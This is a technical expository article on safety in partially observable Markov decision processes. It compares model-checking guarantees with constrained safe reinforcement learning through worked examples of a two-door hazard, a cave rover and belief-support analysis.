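# Safety verification of partially observable decision problems and safe reinforcement learning

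## Acting safely without seeing the whole state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions while seeing only part of its environment's state. The agent could be a robot with a poor camera, or a doctor who must start treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a handbook chapter, lists later applications in robot navigation, medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and the management of invasive species.

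Two research communities study how to keep an agent that cannot see the whole state from doing harm, and both call a successful result "safe". Researchers in formal verification model the agent's environment and prove statements about the model. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train the agent by trial and error and try to keep the harm within a limit, often without a model.

### States, actions and observations

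A POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. If the robot tries to move east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays in place with probability 0.4. One cell is labelled "hazard" and another "goal".

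A policy is a rule that chooses actions. In an MDP it can often be a table with one action for each state. Most applications assign a reward R(s, a) to each action in each state and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When a run has no fixed end, the total is usually discounted, with a reward t steps from now multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, note that the expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total of a run that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, so discounting amounts to an assumption about how long the agent will act.

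In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. After action a leads to state s′, it receives observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). Kwiatkowska and her co-authors instead give each state one fixed observation, which several states may share. This loses no generality, because any model with noisy observations has an equivalent of this kind that is only polynomially larger.

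The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. A policy for a POMDP is a function from histories to actions, or to probability distributions over actions. If two runs pass through different states but produce the same actions and observations, the policy must return the same action or distribution in both.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warn in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best policy that treats the latest observation as the state can perform arbitrarily badly, because states that look identical may call for different actions. The robot on the grid has this problem when two of its cells look alike. If it always makes the same move in both cells, it cannot reach the goal while avoiding the hazard. A robot that remembers its moves can go east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right cell, before turning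 south.

### The belief

Histories grow longer with every step, so a policy defined on histories is awkward to write down. The standard remedy is the belief: the probability distribution over hidden states, given all past actions and observations. Write b(s) for the probability of state s under the current belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

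The sum gives the probability of each next state s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. The factor O(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely. The denominator is the total of the numerators over all s′, so the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has it, further detail about the past would add no information about the present state. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, which the agent can always compute. However, there are infinitely many beliefs even when there are only two hidden states. All of this also assumes that T and O are correct. If the agent uses the wrong error rate for its sensor, its belief will be wrong even if it does the calculation correctly.

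### Two doors and a noisy sensor

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. A hazard is behind one of them, with probability 0.5 for each side, and opening the other door reaches the goal. At each step the agent may listen, open a door, or stop. Listening does not move the hazard, and it yields the observation "left" or "right", which matches the hazard's side with probability 0.8. Opening a door or stopping ends the run.

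Let b be the belief that the hazard is on the left, and suppose that the agent listens and hears "left". The update gives

b = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A second "left" raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.941, and a third raises it to 0.985. Each "left" multiplies the odds by four and each "right" divides them by four, so one "left" cancels one "right". However long the history, the belief depends only on the lead n, which is the number of times the agent has heard "left" minus the number of times it has heard "right". The belief is then 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 1).

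| Lead of "left" over "right" | Belief that the hazard is on the left | Risk of harm if the agent opens the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

The most probable state is the same in the last three rows, but the risk differs by a factor of thirteen, so an agent that tracked only the most probable state could not tell these situations apart. The agent's belief in that state also never reaches one, however long it listens. Only stopping at once rules out harm entirely, but then the agent never reaches the goal.

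The example is based on the "tiger problem", which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman used in both of their papers. In that problem, listening identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85, and the tiger moves to a random door after each opening. In the 1998 version, the agent gains 10 for opening the right door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door and loses 1 each time it listens. The best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. The agent then believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on that side, so it still meets the tiger in about three openings out of a hundred. When the sensor's accuracy drops to 0.65, the best policy waits for a lead of five, and the risk at each opening is about four in a hundred. These risks follow from the reward and penalties rather than from a chosen safety level, so anyone who wanted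 a particular level of risk would have to specify it separately.

### Checking one policy and searching for a safe one

Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property. The proof covers every run the model allows, not just the runs somebody tested. If the model includes choices, the property may concern one policy, all policies, or whether a good policy exists.

Checking a given policy is the easiest of these tasks. The policy fixes every choice, so the system becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Take the policy "listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door". A short calculation on the resulting chain shows that the agent opens the hazardous door with probability 1/17, or 0.059, and listens 2.9 times on average. The policy therefore fails a requirement that the risk be at most 0.05.

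A policy can still meet the requirement by waiting for a lead of three, which lowers the risk to 1/65, or about 0.015, but requires listening 4.8 times on average. Finding one such policy proves that a safe policy exists. Proving that none exists is much harder, because the proof has to cover every function from histories to actions, and there are infinitely many. For POMDPs with no limit on the length of a run, no algorithm can settle such questions in every case.

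Kwiatkowska and colleagues reserve "verification" for proving that a property holds under every policy, and they call the search for one policy that achieves it "strategy synthesis". The two-door model fails verification for any interesting safety property, because a policy could listen until it was almost certain which door was hazardous and then deliberately open that door. Proving a property for all policies suits a designer who does not know what controller the system will have. A designer who is still building the controller needs synthesis, and one who already has a controller needs to check only that one.

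Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) illustrate how far apart such answers can be in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, using a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They computed the policy with the best chance of winning and found that it picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, while the best policy for the cherries reaches 0.912. They also made a version in which somebody secretly removes fruit before play begins. A player who could see the trees would win with probability 0.666, while one who relies on observations wins with probability 0.660 at best. An analysis that ignores the fact that the state is hidden would give the higher figure. The gap is small in that game, but in the two-door example its size depends on how much risk the requirement allows. An agent that saw the hazard would always reach the goal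 unharmed. An agent that has to listen can get as close to that as it likes by waiting for a larger lead, and with a lead of three it succeeds 64 times out of 65. If the requirement allows no risk, however, it must never open a door, so its chance of reaching the goal is zero.

### Two traditions

Probabilistic model checking is the branch of verification for models of this kind. The user describes the system in a modelling language and states the property in temporal logic, a formal notation for claims such as "the robot reaches the goal and does not enter the hazard on the way". In the workflow Volk and colleagues describe, a program builds the full table of states and transitions from the description. The board game, though it looks small, has 22,469 states. The program then solves equations that relate each state's value to those of its successors. It returns a yes or no, or a probability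 to within a stated precision, and often a policy that attains it. PRISM and Storm are two widely used programs. The result holds for the model, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model is right about whatever matters for safety.

Reinforcement learning starts without a model. The agent acts, receives a reward and an observation, and gradually changes its policy so that the expected reward goes up. To find out what an action does it has to try it, and this is where the danger lies: an agent that knows nothing about the two doors discovers the hazard by opening the wrong one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state flatly that reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee, either during learning or after it, since even an agent acting on its best current knowledge may choose an unsafe action. They sort the remedies into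 three families:

- Changing the reward, so that unsafe actions cost the agent something. The loss of 100 in the tiger problem works like this, and the risk that remains depends on how large the penalty is.
- Adding a cost constraint. The designer counts harm separately from reward and sets a limit on its average, for instance 0.05 harms per run, and the agent looks for the best policy within that limit.
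- Blocking actions while the agent runs. A component called a shield could withhold both "open" actions until the lead reaches three.

Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call constraints the most popular way to model the problem. The field's boundaries are not fixed, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, adds "restraining bolts", which steer learning by restricting unsafe behaviour, to the same three approaches. Shields already combine verification and reinforcement learning, because they are usually built by running a model checker and giving the result to a learning agent.

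Goodall and colleagues define the aim of safe learning as finding an optimal policy π* such that π* ⊨ φ, where φ is the safety specification and ⊨ means "satisfies". A model checker could use the same formulation, but what counts as satisfying a specification varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, allows limits on an expected quantity, on a probability, or on what happens in each state. A proof about a model and a constraint on a learning agent may therefore guarantee different things, even if both are written with ⊨. In the two-door example, an average of at most 0.05 harms per run is the same requirement as a probability of harm of at most 0.05, since a run contains at most one harm. The two requirements differ in the tiger problem, where the agent faces a new pair of doors after every opening and a run can therefore contain several harms.

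## What counts as safe: probabilities, costs and histories

Verification and safe reinforcement learning use at least six safety requirements, each a condition on a policy in a given model. Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action at that step, U is the set of unsafe states and G is the set of goal states. Pr and E are the probability and expected value over all runs the policy can produce, including the randomness in the initial state.

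| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Almost-sure avoidance | Pr(sₜ ∉ U for every t) = 1 |
| Reach-avoid | Pr(sₜ ∈ G for some t, and sₖ ∉ U for every k ≤ t) ≥ p |
| Threshold over a whole run | Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ |
| Threshold at each time step | Pr(sₜ ∈ U) ≤ δ for every t |
| Expected-cost constraint | E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d |
| Cost constraint at every history | W(h) + γᵗ V(h) ≤ d for every history h the policy can produce |

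In the last two rows, c is a nonnegative cost, d is the budget and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when there is no discounting. In the last row, t is the length of the history h, W(h) is the expected cost so far, and V(h) is the expected cost still to come.

Almost-sure avoidance requires harm to have probability zero, so a policy violates it whether harm has probability one in a billion or one half. In a finite model, whether the requirement can be met depends only on which states the agent might be in, so methods for it can use belief supports instead of beliefs. In the two-door example, only policies that never open a door satisfy it.

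Reach-avoid is the only requirement in the table that includes a task. An agent that immediately stops in front of the two doors satisfies all the others without completing the task. Verification usually includes the task in the requirement, while constrained reinforcement learning expresses it through the reward.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations for agents that can see the state. Some require the total cost of a run, or the cost of each action, to stay within a limit with probability one. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) combines cost and probability by allowing the total cost of a run to exceed the budget d with probability at most δ.

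### Which requirement implies which

Some of these requirements are strictly stronger than others:

- Almost-sure avoidance implies a threshold over the whole run for every δ, and is the same as the threshold with δ = 0. The reverse fails for any positive δ. Opening a door at a lead of three carries a risk of 1/65, which meets a threshold of 0.05 but not the almost-sure requirement.
- Reach-avoid with probability p implies a whole-run threshold of 1 − p, provided the run ends at the goal. Without that proviso the agent could reach the goal and then walk into the hazard. The reverse fails because of policies that stop at once.
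- A threshold over the whole run implies the same threshold at each step, since a run that is unsafe at step t is unsafe at some step. The reverse holds only when the unsafe states are absorbing, meaning that a run which enters them never leaves. The probability of being in U can then only grow, and its final value is the probability of ever having entered.
- A limit of δ on the expected number of unsafe steps implies a whole-run threshold of δ. Wachi and colleagues prove this with Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.
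- A cost constraint at every history implies the ordinary expected-cost constraint, because the empty history at the start is one of the histories. The reverse fails, and the rover described below is the standard counterexample.

The middle three can differ widely, as the tiger problem shows. Under the best policy, the probability of harm at any step is at most about 0.03. Over 20 openings, the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46, and the expected number of harms is 0.6. A designer who wrote "at most 3%" without specifying "per step" or "per run" could get either a fairly careful agent or one that comes to harm in nearly half of its 20-opening runs.

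An expected-cost constraint also limits the probability of a high-cost run, but only loosely. Since costs are never negative, a budget of d on the expected cost means that the probability of a run costing m or more is at most d/m (Markov's inequality). With a budget of 5, up to half of all runs can cost 10.

Wachi and colleagues also show that a total budget can be expressed as a limit on the expected cost at each step. Each limit depends on the cost the policy has already incurred, and so on the policy itself. A fixed list of limits would not be equivalent. For example, a total budget of 0.1 over two steps allows a cost of 0.1 at either the first step or the second, but fixed limits that allow both options would also allow 0.1 at both steps.

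### When an expected cost is a probability

The requirement of model checking, a threshold on the probability of harm, and the requirement of constrained reinforcement learning, a limit on expected cost, coincide under one choice of cost. Suppose that the unsafe states are absorbing. Charge a cost of 1 at the step when the run first enters U, and 0 at every other step. Let τ be the step of entry, with τ = ∞ if the run never enters U. Without discounting, the total cost C of a run is 1 if τ is finite and 0 otherwise, so

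E[C] = 1 · Pr(τ < ∞) + 0 · Pr(τ = ∞) = Pr(τ < ∞).

The constraint E[C] ≤ 0.1 therefore permits the same policies as requiring the probability of harm to be at most 0.1. The derivation does not depend on what the agent observes, so it holds for POMDPs as well as MDPs. If the unsafe states are not absorbing, the modeller can extend the state with a flag for whether the run has already entered U, and assign the cost only when the flag changes.

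The equality matters to learning researchers because ordinary learning algorithms can handle a sum of costs, which has the same form as a sum of rewards. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that an agent without a model can estimate the probability that it stays safe, but has no straightforward way to optimise its policy against that probability. The paper therefore replaces the probabilities with costs that equal 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

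Discounting breaks the equality. With a discount factor γ below 1, the same cost gives

E[C] = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(τ = t),

which is smaller than the probability of harm whenever harm can come after step 0. The table gives the highest probability of harm that a discounted budget of 0.1 permits when γ = 0.99 and all the harm comes at a single step.

| Step at which harm occurs | Discounted cost of one harm | Highest probability of harm permitted |
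|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| 230 | 0.099 | 1 |

From step 230 onwards, the agent can cause harm in every run and still keep within the budget.

Discounting assumes that the process ends at a random time, after 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99, and the discounted figure is the probability that harm occurs before then. This is the right quantity for a device that goes out of service at random, but it understates the risk for a machine that has to work for a thousand steps. Many researchers choose γ to make learning stable, and this incidentally determines how much risk the constraint permits at late steps.

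If the run has a known last step T, the designer can correct for the discount. Every harm has a weight of at least γᵀ, so the probability of harm is at most the discounted cost divided by γᵀ. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.1 over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of about 0.037 is enough. This budget is stricter than necessary if some of the harm would come early.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out a similar correction for a method they use to train a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their target is to stay in a safe set from step 0 to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. They assign a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe states to at most δ,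 which implies the target. With a discount factor γ below 1, the permitted probability of leaving the safe set rises from δ to at most δ + δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ). For δ = 0.1, T = 100 and γ = 0.99, the sharper version of their formula gives 0.17. They still discount because it worked better in their experiments, and they note that a tighter constraint would restore the original target.

The result of Mestres and colleagues holds in only one direction, and they stress that the two formulations are not equivalent, because the cumulative constraint counts every unsafe step instead of only the first. A policy that enters the unsafe set in 5% of runs and stays there for ten steps has a harm probability of 0.05 but an expected count of 0.5. A cumulative constraint with a limit of 0.1 would reject this policy, although it meets a whole-run threshold of 0.1. Their framework also accepts a constraint on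 any function of the whole run, including one that equals 1 if the run was ever unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a designer can avoid rejecting such policies by constraining the probability directly.

### What an average permits

Even when the expected cost equals the probability of harm, it is an average over runs, and the agent may spread the risk unevenly among them. Suppose the agent in front of the two doors has time to listen only once, and the budget for harm is 0.1. Opening the more promising door after one observation carries a risk of 0.2, which exceeds the budget. But the agent can toss a coin and open the door only on heads, stopping on tails. It then comes to harm with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which just meets the budget, and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. No policy with a single observation can reach the goal with higher probability and stay within the budget. Yet the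 risk is zero in half of the runs and 0.2, twice the budget, in the other half.

Forbidding coin tosses would not change this. The agent could open the right-hand door if it hears "left" and stop if it hears "right". This policy uses no randomness of its own, yet it has the same chances of harm and success, because the first observation is as random as a coin toss.

When costs can add up over a run, the spread can be much wider. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example with two actions, where "left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" stops both. If total damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns the same average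 reward, but one run in six ends with no damage, a third exceed 5, and about 6% reach 15 or more.

*SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of expected-cost constraints, that they let a policy offset rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. It instead applies a function to each run's total cost before averaging, so that large totals count for more. If the function equals 1 for totals above the budget and 0 for the rest, the average is the probability of exceeding the budget, and the constraint is the mixed one that *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* uses. Constraining the transformed cost gives better control over the worst runs, but it is harder to work with because whether a policy qualifies depends on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean.

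Learning introduces a second kind of probability, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner executes meets an expected-cost constraint. That probability is over the data and the random choices made in learning. If δ = 0.01, we can be 98% sure that the average cost is within the limit, but more than 2% of individual runs may still exceed the budget.

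### The rover in the cave

In the coin-toss policy, the agent exceeds the risk limit on some runs because it takes no risk on others. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that this is a defect in the definition of constrained POMDPs, and illustrate it with a rover in a cave.

The rover can leave the cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A is worth more, but it contains rocks with probability 0.5. Driving over rocks damages the wheels and incurs a cost of 10. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly with probability 0.8, the same accuracy as the listening agent's.

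The analysis reduces the story to a model with round numbers and no discounting. The rover can choose B at the outset, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, or head for A and get one reading on the way. Driving through A brings a reward of 12, and a cost of 10 if there are rocks. With probability 0.5 the reading is "rocky", which raises the rover's belief that there are rocks in A to 0.8 and the expected cost of driving through it to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.2 and the expected cost is 2.

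The policy that always takes tunnel A, whatever the reading, has an expected cost at the start of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so it meets the constraint, and its expected reward is 12. Choosing B at the outset also has an expected cost of 5 but earns only 10. Any policy that turns away from A after a reading, or that mixes the two policies at random, earns less than 12, so always taking A is optimal.

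In half of its runs, the rover reads "rocky" and drives on with an expected remaining cost of 8, over the budget of 5, even though it could still switch to B at an expected cost within the budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It results from how the problem is posed, so a better algorithm would only find this policy more reliably. Ruling out randomized policies would not help, because this policy is already deterministic.

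Ho and colleagues themselves defend the rover's behaviour as "mathematically correct". The designer asked for an expected cost of at most 5, measured from the start of the run, and the policy meets that limit. If an operator sends out a hundred rovers and can afford 500 units of repairs, the policy that always takes A will, on average, use the whole repair fund and bring back 1,200 units of reward instead of 1,000. This operator would be wrong to have rovers turn back on a "rocky" reading. The defence is weaker if there is only one rover, or if each run exposes a different person to harm, because the people in the "rocky" half of the runs get no benefit from the low risk in the other half. A limit on expected cost allows low costs in some runs to offset high costs in others, so whether the policy is pathological depends on whether that offsetting is acceptable.

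A second objection, which applies regardless of that choice, is that many systems replan as they receive new information and may then depart from the original plan. If the rover replans after reading "rocky", with the same budget of 5, it switches to tunnel B. The original plan's value depended on the reward from A in that case, so the rover would have done better to choose B at the outset. In simulations of this model by Ho and colleagues, an existing solver for constrained POMDPs earned an average of 12.00 when it followed its original plan and 6.12 when it replanned at each step. Choosing B at the outset earns 10.

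### A budget at every history

To rule out such policies, Ho and colleagues impose the last requirement in the table of definitions. In their notation, with bₜ for the belief after history hₜ, a policy must satisfy

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V(bₜ) ≤ d

at every history it can reach. An equivalent form keeps a running account of the remaining budget. The account starts at d, and after each step the agent subtracts the expected cost of the action it took and divides by γ:

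d(hₜ₊₁) = (d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

The expected future cost must never exceed the amount in the account. They call a constrained POMDP with this requirement a recursively constrained POMDP.

The rover's remaining budget is still 5 after the reading, because driving up to the tunnel costs nothing. The expected cost of continuing through A after "rocky" is 8, so the policy that always takes A is no longer admissible. The best admissible policy is to choose B at the outset, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5. The average cost is the same as before and the reward is 2 units lower, but no run reaches a point where the expected remaining cost exceeds the remaining budget.

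In the two-door example, the effect of imposing the constraint at every history depends on how long the agent can listen. With one observation and a risk budget of 0.1, opening a door always carries a risk of 0.2, so the agent must stop without opening one, and its chance of reaching the goal drops from 0.4 to zero. If it can go on listening, it waits until the observations favoring one door outnumber those favoring the other by two. The risk is then 1/17, or about 0.059, at every history before it opens a door, and the constraint does not reduce its chance of reaching the goal.

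The coin toss fails for a less obvious reason. Just before the toss, the expected future harm is 0.1, which is within the budget. But a history records actions as well as observations, so once the coin has come up heads and the agent has opened the door, the expected harm given that history is 0.2, which exceeds the budget. Each outcome of a random choice must therefore stay within the budget by itself. This means the agent never needs to randomise, because it can always take the best admissible action. Ho and colleagues prove that a recursively constrained POMDP has an optimal deterministic policy whenever it has an admissible policy at all, which is not always true of an ordinary constrained POMDP.

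They compared the two kinds of constraint on six benchmark problems. The existing solver produced policies that broke the constraint at some history in 36% to 75% of runs, while their own method never did. This shows how common the rover's behaviour is, but the comparison is uneven because the existing solver is not designed to satisfy the constraint at every history. The new method earned less reward, by an amount that varied between problems. In one version of a rock-sampling problem, it earned 11.77, against 11.98 for the existing solver. In a larger version of the cave, with three tunnels, it earned 1.03 against 1.61, with an average cost of 0.44 against 1.01. In that cave, the existing solver's rover drove into the tunnel with the highest reward 51% of the time even after observing rocks.

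The account tracks expected costs, not actual ones, which matters when the agent later learns what an action cost. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first action costs 1 or 0 with equal probability. The account falls by 0.5 in either case. If the agent then learns that the action cost nothing, it may still incur only 0.5 more. If it learns that the action cost 1, it may also incur 0.5 more, for a total of 1.5. An agent that can observe its costs could keep a more accurate account by subtracting the actual costs, and Wachi and colleagues use such an account for limits that must hold with probability one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to single actions. A component computes a cost limit for the next action from the remaining budget and time, and replaces any action that would exceed it.

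### Bellman's principle

The dispute over the rover is an instance of an older dispute about dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem backwards from its end. Dynamic programming depends on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy for the whole problem is also optimal for the problem that starts at any state the policy can reach. Without a constraint, the principle holds for MDPs, and for POMDPs when beliefs are treated as states. The rover's policy violates it, at least on a plain interpretation, because taking A is optimal from the start but breaks the constraint if the problem starts at the "rocky" reading.

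Moshe Haviv pointed out the same violation in 1996 for agents that can see the state. In his example, a process moves at the start to one of two places with equal probability. In the first, it has no further choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the second, it can choose action a, which earns a reward of 10 per step, or action b, which earns 20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. The constraint limits the expected time in bad states to 12.5%. Choosing b would give an average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the policy must choose a. If the process had started in the second place, b would have met the constraint. The agent there gives up half of its reward only because the process could have moved to the first place instead.

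Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied to Haviv that the principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way. A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal at each later state, but under a different limit, which they call the "residual slackness". In Haviv's example, the first place uses so much of the allowance that only 5% remains for the second, since (20% + 5%)/2 = 12.5%. Action a is the right choice under that 5% limit.

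Their theorem concerns long-run averages and visible states, but the same arithmetic applies to the rover. After "not rocky" the rover expects to spend only 2, so after "rocky" it may spend up to 8 and still average 5. With a limit of 8 instead of 5, taking A after "rocky" is optimal, and Bellman's principle holds again. This supports the defence that the rover merely does what the designer asked, but it is less help in finding the policy. The limit after "rocky" depends on what the policy does after "not rocky", so solving either part requires the solution to the other. Ho and colleagues object to policy-dependent subproblems for this reason. In their own formulation, the belief and the remaining budget together determine the best continuation, and dynamic programming works as usual.

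Chong and colleagues also concede much of Haviv's complaint, using a lottery example. A person wants to be penniless at most 30% of the time on average. Without a win, the person can keep this to 20%, which leaves 10 percentage points unused. That unused allowance, divided by the probability of winning, passes to the winning branch. If the chance of a win is one in a thousand, the limit after a win is so high that it excludes nothing, and the optimal policy is to squander the prize.

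The lottery arithmetic also applies to harm. If a branch has probability q and the other branches are harmless, an overall budget of d permits an expected cost of d/q within that branch. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of harm therefore allows an agent to cause harm every time it receives an observation that occurs once in a hundred runs. An expected-cost constraint restricts the agent least in the rarest situations, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers.

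Haviv's own remedy was to apply the limit to every run instead of the average. Chong and colleagues note that no policy can then satisfy the constraint in his example, because half of the runs end up in the place with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. A limit on every run is even stricter for an agent with a noisy sensor, which could never open either of the two doors. Ho and colleagues present their constraint as a middle way that tolerates a cost above the budget only when it comes from the agent's uncertainty about the state.

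Chong and colleagues suggest instead that a constraint should apply only to the consequences of decisions the agent controls. In Haviv's example, the constraint would then limit only the time spent in the second place's bad states, so the agent could choose b. The advice is also relevant to a constraint imposed at every history, because bad luck can make such a constraint impossible to satisfy. If tunnel B did not exist and the rover had to go through A, its expected cost after a "rocky" reading would be 8, so no policy would be admissible, even though the average cost would still be 5. A designer who wants the constraint to hold at every history has to give the agent a low-cost alternative, such as the option to stop in the two-door example.

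## What can be proved when the model is known

Once a designer has chosen a requirement, the next step is to find out whether any policy meets it. If the states, probabilities and observations of the POMDP are all known, this is a purely computational problem. An algorithm can always find the answer for some of the requirements in the last section but not for others, and requirements that differ in this way can be worded almost identically. For instance, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability one, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether there are policies that bring the probability arbitrarily close to one.

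### From beliefs to belief supports

The belief MDP is the MDP from the first section whose states are beliefs. After taking action a in belief b, the agent observes o with probability Pr(o | b, a) and moves to the belief given by Bayes' rule. In the two-door example, there is one belief for each lead of "left" over "right". Listening at a lead of 0 moves the agent to a lead of 1 or −1, with probability 0.5 each. At a lead of 1, it hears "left" again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and moves to a lead of 2. Otherwise, it returns to 0.

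The standard methods for MDPs would work on the belief MDP if it were finite. The highest probability of reaching a goal in a finite MDP can be computed in polynomial time, as Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues recall in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020). But the belief MDP of the two-door example is infinite, with a state for every whole number.

Almost-sure requirements allow a drastic simplification. Fix a policy, and let Pr_b(harm) be the probability that it ever leads to harm from belief b. This is an average over the hidden states:

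Pr_b(harm) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr_s(harm)

Here Pr_s(harm) is the probability of harm when the true state is s. No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when Pr_s(harm) = 0 for every state with b(s) > 0. The same argument applies to reaching the goal with probability one, which means missing it with probability zero. A policy that meets an almost-sure requirement from one belief therefore meets it from every belief with the same support.

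Whether an agent can avoid harm with probability one also depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Harm has positive probability if and only if some finite sequence of possible steps leads to it. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) note in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that avoiding harm with probability one is therefore the same as avoiding it in every possible run. This equivalence doesn't hold for reaching a goal. An agent that tosses a coin until it gets heads succeeds with probability one, although an endless run of tails is possible. Whether an agent can reach a goal with probability one still depends only on which transitions are possible. If an agent in a finite model always has a path to the goal, and follows it with at least some fixed positive probability, it reaches the goal with probability one.

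In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) use these facts to replace the belief MDP with a finite one, the belief-support MDP, whose states are belief supports. If the agent takes action a in support B and observes o, the new support consists of the states compatible with o that a can lead to from some state in B. A support is unsafe if any of its states is unsafe, but it is a goal only if all its states are goals.

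The example's two hidden states are L and R, named after the side of the hazard. The agent starts with the support {L, R}. It can hear "left" or "right" in either state, so listening leaves the support unchanged, whether the lead is 1 or 1,000.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, count it as an advantage that errors in the transition probabilities cannot change the answer. The answer is the same whether the sensor is correct with probability 0.8 or 0.99. The model does have to be right about what is possible. If a designer rounded an accuracy of 0.9999 up to 1, a single observation would appear to reduce the support to one state, and the analysis would wrongly conclude that the agent could open a door without risk.

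### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of belief supports from which some policy meets an almost-sure requirement. If the requirement is only to avoid harm, an algorithm can find the region by elimination:

1. Start with every support that contains no unsafe state.
2. In each remaining support, rule out any action that could lead, under some observation, to a support outside the set.
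3. Remove the supports that have no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

There are finitely many supports, so the procedure ends. From each remaining support, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it in the set, so it can keep choosing such actions forever. From every removed support, the agent faces some risk of harm whatever it does.

A reach-avoid requirement needs a second test. Each remaining support must have a path, using only the remaining actions, to a goal support. The algorithm removes supports without such a path, then returns to step 2 because each removal may rule out more actions elsewhere. Junges and colleagues call a set "deadlock-free" if it passes the first test and "productive" if it passes both.

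In the two-door example, opening either door from {L, R} might lead to harm, so the procedure rules out both actions. Listening and stopping remain, and {L, R} belongs to the winning region for avoidance. Neither action leads to the goal, however, so the second test removes {L, R}. The winning region for the reach-avoid requirement contains {L} and {R}, the supports of an agent that knows where the hazard is, but an agent that starts from {L, R} can never reach either by listening.

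Now suppose the agent can also look through a keyhole, which shows where the hazard is with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows nothing. Looking leads from {L, R} to {L}, to {R} or back to {L, R}. None of these is unsafe, and there is now a path to the goal, so {L, R} passes both tests. The agent looks until it sees the hazard, which takes ten attempts on average, and then opens the other door.

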